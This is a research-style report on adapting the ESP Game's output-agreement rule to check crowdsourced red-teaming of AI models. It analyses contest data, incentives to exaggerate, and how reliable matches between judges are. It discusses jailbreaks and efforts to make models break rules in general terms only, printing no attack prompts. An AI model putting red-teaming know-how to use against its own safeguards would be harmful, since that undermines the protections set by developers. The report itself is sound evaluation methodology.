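# Using output-agreement games to crowdsource red-teaming of AI models

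## How the ESP Game checks answers, and why red-teaming needs a check

Red-teaming an AI model means trying to make it misbehave in order to find its faults. The term comes from war games, in which the red team plays the enemy, and it spread to computer security and then to AI. For chatbots and other language models, red-teaming mostly means writing adversarial prompts, which are inputs meant to make a model break a rule it should follow.

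Since 2023, developers and nonprofit groups have invited the public to red-team AI models at hacker conventions and in online contests with prizes. Skilled participants can come from unexpected professions. The best performer in the original Arena, a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, was a Melbourne lawyer, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). But a crowd also submits more than a small staff can read, and some of the submissions are wrong.

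Output agreement is one possible way to check crowdsourced red-teaming. Two players see the same input, cannot communicate, and score only when their answers match. The rule comes from the ESP Game, which used it in 2003 to collect labels for hundreds of thousands of images without anyone checking each label. Whether it could also be used to collect adversarial prompts, or judgements that a model has failed, depends on how much red-teaming resembles labelling images.

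### What public red-teaming has to check

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe how most red-teaming of generative AI works. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and then analyse the evidence. The analysis is harder when the red-teamers are a crowd.

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tested models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes and a board of 21 tasks, and that seven graders scored the results. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations and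 6,384 submissions, each from a player who believed they had completed the task. If only one grader checked each submission, each grader had an average of more than 900 to check. The organisers accepted 2,702 submissions, or 42%. (The slides give the rate as 45.39%, which doesn't match their own counts.) More than half of the claimed successes were therefore not accepted, although the players had seen the responses themselves.

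A few of those tasks had answers that could be checked against known facts. One asked players to get a hidden credit card number out of the model, and the number they got was either right or wrong. That task drew 2,350 conversations, more than any other. Several misinformation tasks required a falsehood that a grader could verify on Wikipedia, which is slower. Another task was to make the model excuse human rights violations, and because a grader can't look up whether a response does that, someone has to read it and decide.

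Anyone judging a model's response needs a rule set in advance. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts, and note that refusing a legitimate request is also a failure. At the 2024 DEF CON event, the standard was the model card, in which the developer states what the model is for and how it should behave, and AI Village's *Rubric* asked whether each report showed a violation of that card. Similarly, a model failure here is a response that breaks a rule the organisers stated before the game began. An author is a player who writes adversarial prompts, and a judge is a player who says whether a response is a model failure.

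Even with a written rule, someone has to read each submission. The 2024 organisers wrote in their rubric that a main worry was "being swamped with submissions". *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) says that 495 participants sent in 200 reports about OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and that each report needed a "mini-peer review". The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because they showed a single instance of a known kind of failure and the panel wanted evidence of a systematic flaw. Two judges who agree about one response in an output-agreement game have likewise confirmed only a single instance.

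Contributors also have reasons to exaggerate. In several of the 2024 reports, spot checks showed that the submitter's argument did not fit their own data. The panel introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts, but participants could mass-produce jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards by concealing what the user wants) and collect $50 for each. The panel stopped paying that rate for them by the end of the first day. Ordinary software bounties have the same problem. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, note that rewards typically grow with the severity of a bug and that reports routinely describe what a flaw could lead to. Using language models to assess the reports did not solve this in their study. Eight models, none of them current, rated at least 45% of 240 reports as more severe than the vendor and the researcher had agreed, whatever the prompting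 method.

AI has made it possible to write bad reports with almost no effort. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting some reports on its open-source products after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the reviewers. Apple capped the number of open reports for a similar reason, according to Ticong's *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (2026). These bounties are for software bugs, not model failures, but AI red-teaming creates the same incentive to submit bad reports, and the sums offered are no longer small. Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest offered $300,000.

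Organisers check red-teaming submissions in several ways. In RedTeam Arena, a public game that LMSYS (2024) launched with a challenge called Bad Words, players try to make a model say particular words, which a computer can check by itself. In GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, two out of three appointed graders must approve a submission. *STAR* (2024), a method for human red-teaming, adds an arbitration step when annotators disagree. None of these systems rewards contributors for agreeing with one another. A brief search of the web and recent research papers in December 2026 found no deployed red-teaming game based on output agreement, though it could have missed a private trial. This report therefore uses other systems to infer how such a game would perform, beginning with the ESP Game, which established the output-agreement rule.

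### The ESP Game, step by step

Von Ahn and Dabbish wanted a text label on every image on the web, for search engines and for the screen readers that blind people use (*Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, 2004). Computer vision could not supply the labels at the time, and manual labelling was tedious and expensive, so they turned labelling into a game.

Every 30 seconds the server pairs the waiting players at random and starts their games. Partners don't know each other's identity and can't communicate. Both see the same image and type guesses of up to 13 characters, without seeing each other's guesses. They match when both have typed the same string, even if one typed it much earlier, and then the next image appears. In the inventors' example, one player tries "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other tries "handbag" and then "purse", so "purse" becomes the label.

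A pair has two and a half minutes for a set of 15 images. Each match earns points, and matching on all 15 earns a large bonus. A player who is stuck can press a pass button, which notifies the partner, but the pair skips the image only if both press it.

The matched word also becomes a taboo word, which later pairs see beside the image and may not type, whether in the singular, in the plural or inside a longer phrase. The first match on a photograph tends to be something general like "man", and banning it pushes the next pair towards something more specific. The 2003 version displayed up to six taboo words per image. When pairs keep passing on an image, the server retires it, and can bring it back some months later in case people have come to describe it differently.

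The ESP Game accepts a word once enough separate pairs of players have matched on it. Its inventors called the required number of pairs the good label threshold and left it adjustable, so it could be 1 or 40, for example. In 2003 they ran the game with a threshold of 1.

Players in the ESP Game are told only to "think like each other" and type the same string, not to describe the image. A word with some private meaning doesn't help, because the partner does not share that meaning. Random words rarely match either, because two players who each drew one word blindly from the game's 73,000-word spelling dictionary would match about once in 73,000 attempts. The image is the one thing both players can see, and each knows the other can see it, so the easiest way to score is to type what it shows. Accuracy is therefore a by-product of coordination, and players will supply it only as long as they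 have nothing easier to coordinate on.

The inventors later called games like this, in which people perform a useful computation as a side effect of play, "games with a purpose", and output agreement became one of three general templates for building them. By July 2008, about 200,000 players had contributed more than 50 million labels to the ESP Game. Researchers still use closely related rules. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), two players each write a sentence describing the same image, over 40 rounds, and both earn more when their sentences are more similar.

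### What the first four months showed

Between 9 August and 10 December 2003, 13,630 people played the ESP Game and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images, or about 93 labels per player. More than 80% of the players came back on another date, and 33 of them played over 1,000 games. Each pair produced an average of 3.89 labels a minute. The inventors calculated that at this rate, 5,000 people playing around the clock could give each of the 425 million images in Google's index one label in 31 days. Judges in a red-teaming game would surely be slower, because reading a model's response takes longer than recognising a photograph.

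Von Ahn and Dabbish tested label quality in three ways. First, they searched for ten randomly chosen labels, including "car", "dog" and "smiling", and found that every image returned made sense. They then asked 15 people who had not played to describe 20 images in six words each. For every image, these people between them came up with at least five of the game's six labels, and their three most common words were all among the game's labels. Finally, they showed 15 other people 20 images with the first six labels that players had matched on. On average, these people would have used 5.1 of the six labels (85%) to describe the image to someone who could not see it, and they thought 0.1 of the six (1.7%) had nothing to do with it.

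These figures are very good for a game that accepted a word after a single match, but they come from a favourable sample. For both studies with human participants, the inventors drew their 20 images from the 1,023 that had more than five labels at the time. An image got that many labels only if successive pairs kept agreeing on new words. The raters therefore never saw the puzzling images on which players gave up and passed, and the 1.7% error rate applies to easy images.

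The players also had little reason to lie, since they came to be entertained and nobody gains from labeling a picture of a dog "cat". The inventors remarked that some cheating was acceptable for image search, because existing methods already attached plenty of irrelevant text to images. Errors do more harm in red-teaming, where a developer might retrain a model on false reports of failure or leave a real failure unfixed because two judges approved the output.

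Still, von Ahn and Dabbish expected some people to cheat for points. A large group could agree on a popular website to type "a" for every image, and its members would match whenever the server paired them. The inventors built in or proposed several safeguards:

- Random pairing among many players, with a common start every 30 seconds, makes it hard for friends to land in the same game.
- The server does not pair two players who share an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), which hinders people from partnering themselves.
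- If the average time to a match drops sharply, a sign of a mass strategy, the server can bring in many pre-recorded partners, which are stored guesses from earlier games.
- A word on which a pair has matched could become taboo for the rest of that pair's session, so that "a" would work only once.
- A threshold above 1 would keep out most labels from subtler schemes, such as typing "one" for the first image and "two" for the second.

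Later versions of the game added test items, images whose common labels the organisers already knew.

### Where red-teaming strains the assumptions

The ESP Game works because two strangers who see a picture of a dog both think of "dog", but strangers who read a model's response may have no such obvious answer in common. McGregor and colleagues report that the 2024 DEF CON panel often had to make judgment calls about harm. In some cases the harm depended on the user's intent, and in others on the culture. Certain depictions of religious figures, for example, are taboo in one place and celebrated in another. In computer security, the same tool can protect a network or break into one. *STAR* treats disagreement between annotators as information worth keeping. Plain output agreement penalizes it, because a pair that disagrees earns nothing, so a judge with an unusual but correct view of a response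 learns to keep it quiet. The inventors of the ESP Game later conceded that rewarding people for thinking alike may not suit tasks that call for creativity, which authors need to find an attack nobody has thought of.

Independence is doubtful too. Random pairing hides the partner's identity, but it does little good if the partners arrive with the same ideas, and red-teamers talk to each other often. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the months around ChatGPT's release. They found that the activity depends heavily on team effort, and their definition of it includes sharing outputs with peers. Gray Swan's contest community had about 15,000 members in its Discord channel, by Kahn's account. A convention like "type 'a'" would spread quickly through a channel like that, and so would a shared opinion about which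 responses count as failures, even if nobody meant to cheat. Players may also rely on the same chatbot, which the game's inventors had no reason to consider in 2003. If two players each paste the response into it and copy its verdict, they will match very often, but their match should count as about one opinion.

The matching rule influences only players who care about points. Inie and colleagues' interviewees acted mainly out of curiosity and for fun, and partly out of concern about the harms of language models. Such people may be excellent red-teamers but may not care about their score. Prize money makes points matter more, but it also attracts the kind of contributors who mass-produced $50 jailbreaks. And in red-teaming, unlike image labelling, some players could have a stake in the answer itself. Someone who relies on a particular jailbreak would not want it confirmed, and could help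 prevent that by passing or by calling the response harmless, losing only a few points.

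## Choosing what players must match on

In the ESP Game, players match on a word that describes a picture. A red-teaming game could ask players to match on any of at least six things. The choice affects how often honest strangers will agree and what the organiser learns when they do. The estimates below draw on how players and annotators behaved in other systems.

| Players match on | Would honest strangers match? | What a match would tell the organiser |
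|---|---|---|
| The prompt itself | Almost never, except on famous prompts | Many people know this prompt |
| The type of attack | Depends heavily on the type | How the prompt works, but not whether it worked |
| A verdict on a fixed response | Usually, but less often on subtle harms | Two people think this response is (or isn't) a model failure |
| The rule broken | Usually for nudity, rarely for stereotypes | What kind of failure it is |
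| The offending passage | Roughly, but seldom word for word | Where the failure is |
| The worse of two responses | Usually, if one is plainly worse | Which is worse, but not whether either breaks a rule |

It is probably best for two players to match on both their verdict on a fixed response and the rule the response breaks. A third player, who doesn't have to match anyone, can then write the prompt.

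### Why matching on prompts fails

The most direct copy of the ESP Game would give two authors the same goal, such as making a model insult its user, and pay them if they wrote the same prompt. Suppose there were only 1,000 possible prompts, all equally likely, and each author wrote 10 of them. The chance of no match would be about 0.99 to the power of 10, or 90%, so the authors would match about 10% of the time. With 100,000 possible prompts, they would match about 0.1% of the time, and there are far more than 100,000 ways to write even a short prompt.

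In practice, authors are more likely to write some prompts than others, which produces more matches but not useful ones. If 30% of authors try the same famous jailbreak, two strangers will match on it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), nearly as often as they match across all 1,000 prompts in the example above. The developer has most likely seen that jailbreak already, while a new attack will earn its author nothing.

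Public submissions seem to vary widely. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) invited the public to find innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. Eighty-eight people submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs, which contained 1,240 different prompts. The repeats were prompts submitted with more than one image, and one person could have submitted all the images for a given prompt.

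The prototype of TagATune, an early sound-labelling game described in Law and von Ahn's *Input-Agreement*, had the same trouble with free text. Two players heard the same 30-second clip and had to type the same description. They chose to pass 36% of the time. Often they had the same idea but worded it differently, for example "cars on a street" and "traffic". Apart from luck, the only strategy that worked was to type something very general. Software could treat differently worded descriptions of the same idea as matches, but in red-teaming the players would still match on the best-known ideas.

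Law and von Ahn replaced output agreement with a rule called input agreement. Two players each hear a clip, and the clips may be the same or different. Each player types descriptions that the other can read, then decides whether the clips are the same. They score only if both are right. In the seven months after the game launched in May 2008, players passed on 2,203 of 439,760 rounds, or 0.5%.

The new rule was not the only change that could have caused that drop. The prototype had used only sounds, many of them hard to recognise, whereas two thirds of the new clips were music. Points now grew with each successive win, and the players were visitors to a public games site instead of participants in a user study. A player with no idea what to type could also guess "same" or "different". Still, the 36% shows how readily people give up when they have to match a stranger's wording, and prompts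 can vary much more than descriptions of a sound.

Even if two players wrote matching prompts, the organiser would not know whether the model had failed. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, put about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. Of these prompts, 53% were labelled "malicious", but only 8.5% got a harmful response from any model. Eighteen prompts got one from all seven models, which is 3.5% of the prompts that got any harmful response. The prompt labels agreed with verdicts on the responses only 50.46% of the time, partly because some labels marked attempts to override a model's instructions, not requests for something harmful. The organiser still needs a judgement about a particular response from a particular model.

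### Other ways to check what an author writes

Input agreement would not supply that judgement. In a red-teaming version, two players would each receive a model's response, describe it to each other and decide whether they had the same one. They could do this by copying out the first few words of the text, without considering whether the response broke a rule. TagATune's players took similar shortcuts. Some transcribed song lyrics, and many typed "same" or "diff" to tell their partner how they were going to vote. Both words were among the game's 50 most common tags.

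The inventors of the ESP Game also described inversion-problem games, in which one player describes something and the other has to work out what it is. In their game Verbosity, a player who has the word "milk" might write that it is white, and the partner tries to guess the word. For red-teaming, the organiser could give an author a rule to attack and ask another player to guess the rule from the model's response. But a correct guess would show only that the response was related to the rule. If the model refuses to explain how to build a weapon, the player could guess the weapons rule as easily as if it had complied.

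An inversion-problem game is useful because the writer doesn't need to write what somebody else writes. This is how sequential verification differs from simultaneous verification, in which two players answer the same question without seeing each other's answers, as in the ESP Game. If one player types "dog", the other's best reply is "dog", and the same holds for any other word, so a game with *n* possible answers has *n* stable outcomes in which both players give the same answer. Which outcome they reach depends on which answer stands out. In one simple model, they choose the answer *d* to a question *q* with the highest value of *p*(*d*) × *r*(*d*, *q*), where *p*(*d*) is how common the answer is in general and *r*(*d*, *q*) is how closely it is tied to the question.

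In sequential verification, one player gives a description, and another then tries to guess the question from it. The first player can use any description that makes the right question the most likely guess, and there are usually many.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, have played both kinds of game with the same 120 words. The simultaneous game yielded 1,878 labels, nearly all single words, of which 384 (20%) were distinct. The sequential game yielded 4,368 labels, averaging 2.6 words each, of which 2,634 (60%) were distinct. For "mathematics", players matched on "add" and "class" in the simultaneous game and wrote phrases like "science with numbers" in the sequential one. The sequential labels included 335 misspellings and the simultaneous ones none, partly because the simultaneous game recorded only labels that both players had typed, and two people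 seldom make the same typing error.

A red-teaming game needs varied attacks and reliable judgments, so it makes sense to let authors write whatever they like and have other players judge the result by matching on a few possible answers.

### What the judges should match on

The most obvious thing for players to match on is a verdict on the model's response. A model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so both players must judge the same stored response. Mishra and colleagues had two people judge 1,050 stored responses, and the two agreed on 92.57% of them. But most of the responses were harmless. One annotator called 161 of them harmful and the other 103, and random verdicts in those proportions would agree 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.664. These counts imply that both annotators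 called 93 responses harmful and that they disagreed on another 78. When at least one of them called a response harmful, the other agreed only a little more than half the time. Raw agreement between model judges can be misleading too. In *AdversaBench* (2026), where most verdicts were failures, raw agreement could be high while kappa was near zero.

People agree less on subtler harms. For *DisaBench* (2026), annotators judged whether responses were harmful to disabled people, with an average kappa of 0.31. They agreed that about 67 of the 525 responses were harmful and split on 143, of which another rater judged 57 harmful. If that rater was right, a game that accepted only matches would have missed nearly half of the roughly 124 harmful responses.

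More detailed answer options would create further disagreements, some of them pointless. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 participants rated responses on a five-point scale of harm, with refusals recorded separately. They disagreed most often about whether a response was a complete refusal or a harmless reply that engaged with the request. A judge in a red-teaming game could call either one "no failure".

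However, a bare verdict doesn't show the developer what went wrong, and two judges who answer at random will match half the time. If the judges must instead choose among eight rules and "no failure", random answers match only about 11% of the time.

Honest judges agree more often on some rules than on others. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, participants said what kind of failure each image showed, and five professional raters answered the same question. Participants marked 821 images as sexually explicit, and at least three raters did so for 769. Participants marked 407 images as showing stereotypes or bias, but at least three raters did so for only 3. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they consider a stereotype. Overlapping rules would cause more mismatches. An insult aimed at an ethnic group could break rules against both harassment and hate speech,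 so the organiser should say which rule takes priority.

Asking judges to match on the type of attack is less promising, because they have to guess what a prompt's writer was trying to do, and the organiser can just ask the writer. Participants in *Adversarial Nibbler* described 164 of their prompts as unsafe combinations of safe concepts, but three or more raters chose that description for only one prompt. Participants reported coded language 147 times, while at least three raters saw it 336 times.

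Judges could also highlight the offending passage. Law and von Ahn mention a game called Squigl, in which two players outline an object in a picture and score according to how much their outlines overlap. For text, the fairest score would be the amount both judges highlighted divided by the amount either highlighted. If one judge marked sentences 3 and 4 and the other marked 4 and 5, they would get one third. If any overlap were enough, judges could highlight everything. A highlighted passage would help the developer and suggest that the judge had read the response. But highlighting is better as an optional extra, because there is nothing in particular to highlight when the failure is a missing warning.

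The last candidate is which of two responses is worse. This resembles the game Matchin, in which two players see a pair of images and each votes for the one they think their partner will prefer. The game combines these votes into a ranking. Matching on the worse response would be a good way to rank failures by severity, but only after other judges had confirmed that they were failures, because players would have to pick a "worse" response even if both were harmless.

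### Games that separate writing from solving

Several games already reward authors for writing things that stump an AI but that people can understand. In *Games for Fairness and Interpretability*, Chu, Gillani and Makini (2020) proposed games of this kind for auditing AI models. In their version of Codenames, a word game in which a "spymaster" gives a partner one-word clues, the human partner's guess counts only if an AI does not make the same guess.

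*WinoGAViL* (Bitton, Bitton-Guetta and colleagues, 2022) describes a game along these lines. A spymaster sees between 5 and 12 images, picks several and writes a one-word cue that connects them, such as "werewolf" for a puppy and a full moon. A rival AI and three other people each try to identify the images from the cue. The spymaster earns a bonus only if the people score at least 80% on average, and the bonus grows as the AI does worse. Without the 80% requirement, the easiest way to beat the AI would be to write a meaningless cue.

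Players produced 5,982 associations, and 3,568 of them (60%) met the 80% standard. With five or six images, people averaged 84% and the rival AI 50%. With 10 or 12, they averaged 80% and 35%. The rival was deliberately small even for 2022, so the gap is weak evidence about current models, but the scoring clearly got spymasters to write cues that were harder for the machine than for people. WinoGAViL works partly because the images the spymaster picked are the correct answer by definition. Red-teaming has no such guarantee, since an author who reports a failure may be wrong.

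Question writers may also avoid risks when their points depend on strangers. In *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022), players wrote yes/no questions to mislead an AI. They earned points when the AI was wrong and lost some if other people, the validators, gave a different answer from theirs. Test items made up 10% of the validators' checks. The final dataset contains 14,343 of the 144,682 questions that players wrote, partly because the organisers dropped every question from unreliable players.

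During the project, the organisers began sending authors daily notices of their rejected questions, with a 3-point penalty. The share of answers that validators confirmed rose by 4.8 percentage points, but the questions became easier. One of the stronger models of the time went from answering 66% correctly to almost 70%. Talmor and colleagues think authors became reluctant to write questions that might be too hard for the validators. Red-teaming authors would have the same reason to prefer blatant failures to subtle ones.

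*Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which players earn more for writing difficult claims, as long as they are not impossible to judge. Players write true or false claims based on Wikipedia, and a voter picks the false one of two. The voter starts with up to 120 points, which shrink as time passes and as the voter asks for evidence, and the writer collects whatever the voter loses. But if the voter chooses wrongly, neither gets anything. The players, who worked at Google, wrote 12,968 claims, and about 80% of the votes were correct. In a red-teaming game, a similar rule could reward a player for a failure that judges recognise only after careful reading.

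A game can also work without a partner. *Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning* (Yadav, Tomar and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the same player asks a model about an image and judges its answer. Half the images are ones the model describes well, and on some questions about these, the server prompts it to include a mistake. Players score by catching these planted mistakes. The game attracted more than 50,000 people in a few weeks. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that players might learn which images count and answer carelessly on the rest, but had not seen this happen. A red-teaming game could plant known failures in the same way, but this would test only whether a judge can recognise similar failures.

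### One author and two judges

Put together, this suggests the following arrangement:

1. The organiser publishes a short list of rules and says who will use the model and for what. An author picks a rule and writes a prompt.
2. The model responds, and the server stores the prompt and the response.
3. The server shows both texts to two randomly chosen judges, who can't see each other's answers or which rule the author picked.
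4. Each judge answers "failure" or "no failure", or passes. A judge who answers "failure" also picks the rule.
5. If their answers match, the pair counts once towards the threshold. If the judges disagree, neither scores, and the server sets the response aside for review.

The judges need to see the prompt to spot a staged failure, where the response looks like a failure only because the prompt dictated its wording or hid its context. An author could also use the prompt to collude with a friendly judge by sending a signal. Judges must also earn points for agreeing on "no failure", or they will soon learn to answer "failure" every time. The author's points can depend on the judges' verdicts. *Adversarial Nibbler* did something similar, giving authors 0.2 points for each of the five raters who called the prompt safe and the image unsafe. Its organisers hired professional raters because they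 thought it unethical to require participants to look at one another's disturbing images. A public game should at least let players refuse to judge.

*STAR*, from Google DeepMind, is the closest precedent in red-teaming. Each red-teamer attacked one assigned rule, and two annotators rated on a four-point scale whether the model had broken it. If their ratings differed by two or more points, the case went to arbitration. Across 8,360 conversations, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa, was 0.50, or 0.47 for a yes or no. DeepMind paid annotators for their time, so the annotators gained nothing by agreeing. Annotators rewarded for agreeing would probably agree more often, but not necessarily because they judged better.

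How well the arrangement works depends on the kind of failure. In a clear case, such as when a shop's chatbot gives out a customer's address despite a rule against it, the judges should match on both the verdict and the rule. Annotators for *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) disagreed about harmful content in only 2.5% to 4.7% of cases, depending on the language. People who rated prompts on a four-point scale for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) agreed most at the two ends. But the organiser needs the game least for clear cases, because software can often handle them. The model judge that Mishra and colleagues used agreed with one of their two annotators on 95.43% of responses, more often than the annotators agreed with each other.

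Suppose a rule forbids stereotypes, and a user asks for a story about a burglary. The model writes one in which the only immigrant is the burglar. *STAR*'s annotators disagreed about cases like this, where harmful stereotypes appeared in fiction. Annotators who belonged to the group under attack also thought the model had broken the hate speech rule more often than other annotators did, in 50% of conversations compared with 41%.

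It is better to have someone review a disputed response, as *STAR* did, than to show it to new pairs until one of them matches. If half of all judges would call the story a failure, a pair will match on "failure" a quarter of the time and on "no failure" just as often, so the first match is decided by chance. The amount of review would vary a lot. Annotators split on 7% of the responses in Mishra and colleagues' study, but on 27% in *DisaBench*.

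A different problem arises when judges lack context. Suppose an assistant must not help anyone get into an account without permission, and it explains how to reset the password on a colleague's account. If the user is an IT administrator, that is ordinary help. *SameFact* (2026) contains 300 pairs of situations in which an AI system takes the same action, and a single fact, such as a record of authorisation, determines whether it is safe. Judges who don't have that fact must make an assumption. If both assume that the user is an intruder, they will match on "failure", and the match will look as reliable as one on a leaked address.

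The organiser can reduce this risk by describing the model's users and telling judges what to assume when a conversation doesn't settle the matter. The author shouldn't provide this context, since an author gains by making the user sound like a criminal. More context doesn't always help model judges. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), explaining the user's request consistently improved their verdicts on one set of prompts but had no significant effect on another. Adding "it depends" as an answer would be risky, because two judges could match every time by choosing it without reading the response.

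## Estimating how much a match between honest judges proves

When two judges match on "failure", the organiser needs to know how likely it is that the model really failed. That depends on how common failures are, how often judges catch them, how often judges flag responses that break no rule, and whether two judges tend to make the same mistakes. The estimates below assume that judges report what they think, although paying for matches can give them reasons not to.

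### If judges make separate mistakes

Suppose the base rate of failures is 5%, so a queue of 10,000 responses contains 500 failures. A judge who flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the acceptable responses will flag 400 of the 500 failures and 950 of the 9,500 acceptable responses. Only about 30% of those flags are correct, even though the judge is right about nearly 90% of all the responses.

A second judge, whose mistakes are independent of the first judge's, flags 80% of those 400 failures and 10% of the 950 acceptable responses. Both judges therefore flag 320 failures and 95 acceptable responses, so a match on "failure" is correct 77% of the time.

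| Judges who must all flag | Failures accepted (of 500) | Acceptable responses accepted by mistake (of 9,500) | Chance that an accepted response is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 400 (80%) | 950 | 30% |
| Two | 320 (64%) | 95 | 77% |
| Three | 256 (51%) | about 10 | 96% |

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of failures a judge flags and *f* the share of acceptable responses a judge flags, then a response flagged by *k* independent judges is a failure with probability

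*b* × *s*ᵏ / (*b* × *s*ᵏ + (1 − *b*) × *f*ᵏ).

Each flag multiplies the odds of a failure by *s*/*f*, which is 8 here. The odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 8 to 19 after one flag, 64 to 19 after two, and 512 to 19 after three.

A base rate of 5% is realistic for some queues. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues tried an automated attack on two older open models, with 520 harmful requests for each, and a human annotator counted 4.2% of one model's responses and 5.0% of the other's as successful attacks. But the base rate would be much higher if authors submitted only what they believed to be failures. Graders at the 2023 DEF CON event accepted 42% of submissions. At that base rate, one flag from the judge in the example would be correct 85% of the time, and two would be correct 98% of the time. At a base rate of 1%, two flags would be correct only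 39% of the time. So a threshold that works when a game opens may become too low as the developer fixes the model and failures get rarer.

Requiring a match also loses real failures. Two judges both flag only 64% of them, and three judges all flag only 51%. In the queue of 10,000, the two judges disagree on 160 failures and both miss another 20. A match on "no failure" is wrong only about 0.3% of the time, though this is partly because 95% of the responses are acceptable.

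### If judges make the same mistakes

Now suppose that every judge mistakes the same 5% of acceptable responses for failures. Each judge still flags 10% of acceptable responses overall, so each must flag about 5.3% of the other acceptable responses. Of the 9,500 acceptable responses, every judge flags the same 475, and two judges both flag about 25 others by separate mistakes. The two judges now match on "failure" for 320 failures and 500 acceptable responses, so a match is correct only 39% of the time.

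A third judge doesn't help. Requiring a third flag removes nearly all of the 25 but none of the 475, and it loses another 64 real failures, so the share of matches that are correct falls to 35%. Some failures may be as obvious to everyone as the 475 false alarms are. If every judge catches the same 60% of failures and independently catches half of the rest, the share is about 41% with either two judges or three.

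The organiser could easily miss this problem, because shared mistakes make judges agree more. Two judges give the same verdict on 81% of responses in the first version of the example and 89% in the second, although a match on "failure" is about half as reliable in the second.

The correlation ρ measures how much judges' mistakes overlap. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each judge flags an acceptable response with probability *f*, two judges both flag it with probability *f*² + ρ*f*(1 − *f*). In the example with 475 universally misleading responses, ρ is 0.47.

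Language models come close to that. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models, none of them current, decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer given by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39. By a standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar models could never raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for e-commerce product labels, with 21 model judges equivalent to about 2.6 votes.

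People seem to overlap less. Kohli estimated very roughly that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kind of task, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. If false alarms in the running example overlapped that much, a match on "failure" would be correct about 58% to 66% of the time. That range is a better guess for human judges than 77% or 39%, but Kohli's task was comparing sentences, which is different from judging a model's response.

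*BabelSafe* (2026) is closer to the proposed game, since ten people judged each response against a stated safety rule. Individual verdicts matched the dataset's label 72.6% of the time, and majority verdicts 82.7%. If errors were independent and all responses were equally difficult to judge, the majority should have reached about 89%. Errors in the labels, which came from a language model, could explain some of the shortfall.

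### Where shared mistakes come from

Alarming wording is one likely source. Wan and colleagues tested an automated moderation tool that flagged 34 of one model's responses that their annotator considered acceptable. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests for help with bombs or other weapons.

People can make a similar mistake. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected 350 short conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, and had 123 Americans rate the chatbot's last response in each one, using 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the ratings in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* and found that some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded safely.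 The rating screen had highlighted the response, so highlighting alone may not prevent this mistake. Judges in a red-teaming game would also see the prompt, so the organiser could include test items that pair an alarming prompt with a safe response.

Two judges who lack the same expertise are more likely to miss the same failure. While labelling responses, Wan and colleagues noticed that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. In DICES, a safety expert and the crowd majority disagreed about 34% of the conversations. The expert alone called 30% unsafe, and the crowd majority alone called 4% unsafe. Five other experts checked each expert label, but they worked for the company that wrote the rating guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter standard rather than seen dangers that the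 crowd missed. Either way, more judges from the same crowd would mostly have confirmed the crowd's view.

Two judges may also consult the same chatbot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for signs of chatbot use, such as pasted text, among 250 paid survey respondents in the summer of 2025. The share they suspected ranged from under 10% on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants, to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. At those rates, both judges in a random pair would be using a chatbot less than 1% of the time on Prolific and more than 64% of the time on Mechanical Turk. Judges might have less reason to use a chatbot than survey respondents, since clicking on a verdict takes less effort than writing an answer, but their chatbot use would also be harder to detect because they would paste less text.

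It would not help much if the partners happened to use different chatbots. In Kohli's panel, the two models with the most correlated errors (0.60) came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly raised the average correlation. *SynthAVE* does report a clearer benefit from mixing developers, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

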